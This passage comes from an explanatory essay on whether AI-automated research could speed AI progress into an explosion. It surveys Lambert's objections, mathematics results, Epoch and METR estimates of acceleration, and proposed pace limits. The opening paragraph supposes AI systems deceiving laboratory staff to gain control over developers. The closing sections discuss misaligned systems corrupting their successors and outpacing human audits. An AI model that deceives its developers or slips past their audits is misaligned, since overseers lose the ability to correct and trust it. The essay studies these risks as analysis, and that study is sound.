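Reed's objection is convincing about tasks such as winning elections and running armies, but less so about control over developers. Systems that do a laboratory's AI research get real feedback from real work all day, so they could become superb at the laboratory's main activity without practising anything else. They would get much less practice at deceiving the staff, because a failed attempt could end the practice. The most likely result of an isolated explosion might therefore be a system that could shape its successors very effectively but was still clumsy with people.

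### Lambert's brakes

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* that progress would also face obstacles inside the laboratory. The essay responded to the scenario *AI 2027*, in which automated research eventually makes progress many times faster.

Lambert thinks steep rises in benchmark scores exaggerate how fast AI is improving, because laboratories treat popular benchmarks as training goals. They can't train on the test questions, but they pay up to millions of dollars for data that look almost identical to them.

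AI research is also messier than writing code that passes a test. Researchers explore their data, develop intuitions and gamble on large training runs. Sometimes they get lucky. Lambert gives the example of the Tülu 3 project, where a small dataset about following instructions turned out to improve mathematics as well. A system that tried thousands of small changes to raise one score would probably be good at routine improvements, but it might never produce the kind of idea that led people to train GPT-3.

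Reinforcement learning may not supply that kind of judgement either. Lambert thinks it mainly strengthens skills in subjects covered in pre-training, and expects progress in entirely new domains to be as slow as in robotics. Chips are also scarce. Meta had about 400,000 but used only 16,000 to train Llama 3, and Lambert doubts that any company would let automated researchers use billions of dollars' worth of hardware that it needed for its customers and its next model.

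One reader who expects rapid progress replied that excellent coding systems would speed up research only about threefold, and that the bigger gains would come later, when AI was better than the best people at the whole job, including the messy parts. So the reader and Lambert agree that coding alone is not enough, and disagree mostly about how long AI will take to master the rest of the job.

Speeding up engineering can speed up overall AI progress by much less. Earlier in 2026, *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that AI was making engineering at leading laboratories about 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Progress also depends on the work of people other than engineers, on experiments, and on larger training runs.

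### What happened in mathematics

Mathematics is the best place to see how quickly an AI skill can grow. In July 2025, the best systems were solving five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad for school pupils. By November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company's newest model had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Formalising a known proof means turning it into a form that software can check, which is very laborious but doesn't require finding the main ideas. The model had also solved two open problems in the physics of black holes, a very mathematical subject.

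The black-hole results fit poorly with part of Lambert's 2025 essay. Lambert saw no sign that language models were on a path like AlphaGo's, and linked their failure to make discoveries to how developers trained them. Training on similar questions can't fully explain the results either, because there were no known solutions to those two problems to copy.

Reed's argument holds up much better, because mathematics is almost exactly the sort of subject in which Reed would expect an isolated system to improve quickly. Mathematicians work in text and have published a great deal of it. Proof-checking software such as Lean also lets a system practise without waiting for people to judge its work, and without needing customers, voters or a laboratory robot.

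Most work has no equivalent of Lean, the software that checks mathematical proofs. AI research falls between mathematics and most other work, because a computer can measure whether a change makes training cheaper but can't easily tell whether a new line of research is worth two years. Many small, measurable improvements might be enough for very fast progress. But if the next big advance depends on judgement, AI's success in mathematics is much weaker evidence that AI will find it soon.

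Automated AI research will probably also involve a lot of work like formalising a known proof, which takes more patience than originality. AI systems may take over that work long before they choose the research programme.

### How fast AI is improving now

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, is the broadest measure of the current pace of AI progress. According to Epoch AI, the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, five points above the previous record and more than the trend predicted. They call this only one data point in the debate about whether AI is speeding up AI research. The index also favours tasks that a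 computer can score, and Hong found that its two top-scoring models still fell short of Epoch's standard for employees.

Better evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which the research organisation's staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025. They tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

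The uncertainty is large. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, and including other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning properly. Still, the result counts against Lambert's forecast that AI progress would show no obvious acceleration. It doesn't settle whether r is above 1, because a one-off speed-up from better tools could look the same as the start of an explosion for a year.

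Kaplan wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and has seen data that few other people have. Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated that algorithmic efficiency was growing about sixfold a year, doubling every four or five months. Both claims support the view that software could drive an intelligence explosion. But Kaplan also called computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and Bogaart and colleagues report that the amount of new AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months. Nobody has yet observed how software would progress without that growth.

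In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that a naive extrapolation of METR's findings could put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors, less than a year away. Mowshowitz acknowledged that the estimates might be wrong or bottlenecks might appear. Reed's argument is compatible with that date but not with broad superintelligence soon afterwards. A laboratory could automate all its research in 2027, but its systems might still need years of real-world practice to surpass specialists in every field.

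### Faster research and control over the laboratory

A laboratory can speed up its research greatly and stay in control. Its AI systems might write all the code and run every experiment while people chose the goals, tested each model independently and stopped any training run they disliked. A laboratory that automated much less but let an AI system decide which models were safe would progress more slowly and be in more danger of losing control.

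Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes separate measures of how much AI research AI does and how well people oversee the systems doing it. METR also judged research automation separately from catastrophic risk in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the company's July 2026 models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

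Speed matters because the faster a laboratory develops new models, the more progress it gives up by pausing to check them. Suppose a thorough audit of a new model takes six weeks. If the laboratory trains a new generation every six months, its staff can finish the audit well before the next generation is due. If it trains one every two weeks, a flaw could pass through three more generations before they find it. The developers would still have the power to delay the next model until the audit was complete, but they would have a strong reason not to, because each delay would set them back three generations and a competitor might not wait.

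The system that did the research would not necessarily gain anything either. If it had aims of its own, it would face the same problem human developers face now, which is how to build something more capable than itself that shares those aims. A system that understood this might prefer not to build a successor. If it had no aims of its own, it could still pass on its faults, as in the invented laboratory with four specialised systems, but nobody would be using the resulting power on purpose.

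Laboratories could agree on precautions before research moves too fast for them to do so. Eth and Davidson suggest that companies promise not to exceed a set pace of software progress, such as five times the recent rate, without strong security, outside approval of major decisions, and monitoring that could stop a misaligned system from corrupting its successors. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan welcomes the idea but points out that this measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn much of what they know about coding and solving scientific problems. A model could therefore become far better at AI research without getting closer to the limit.
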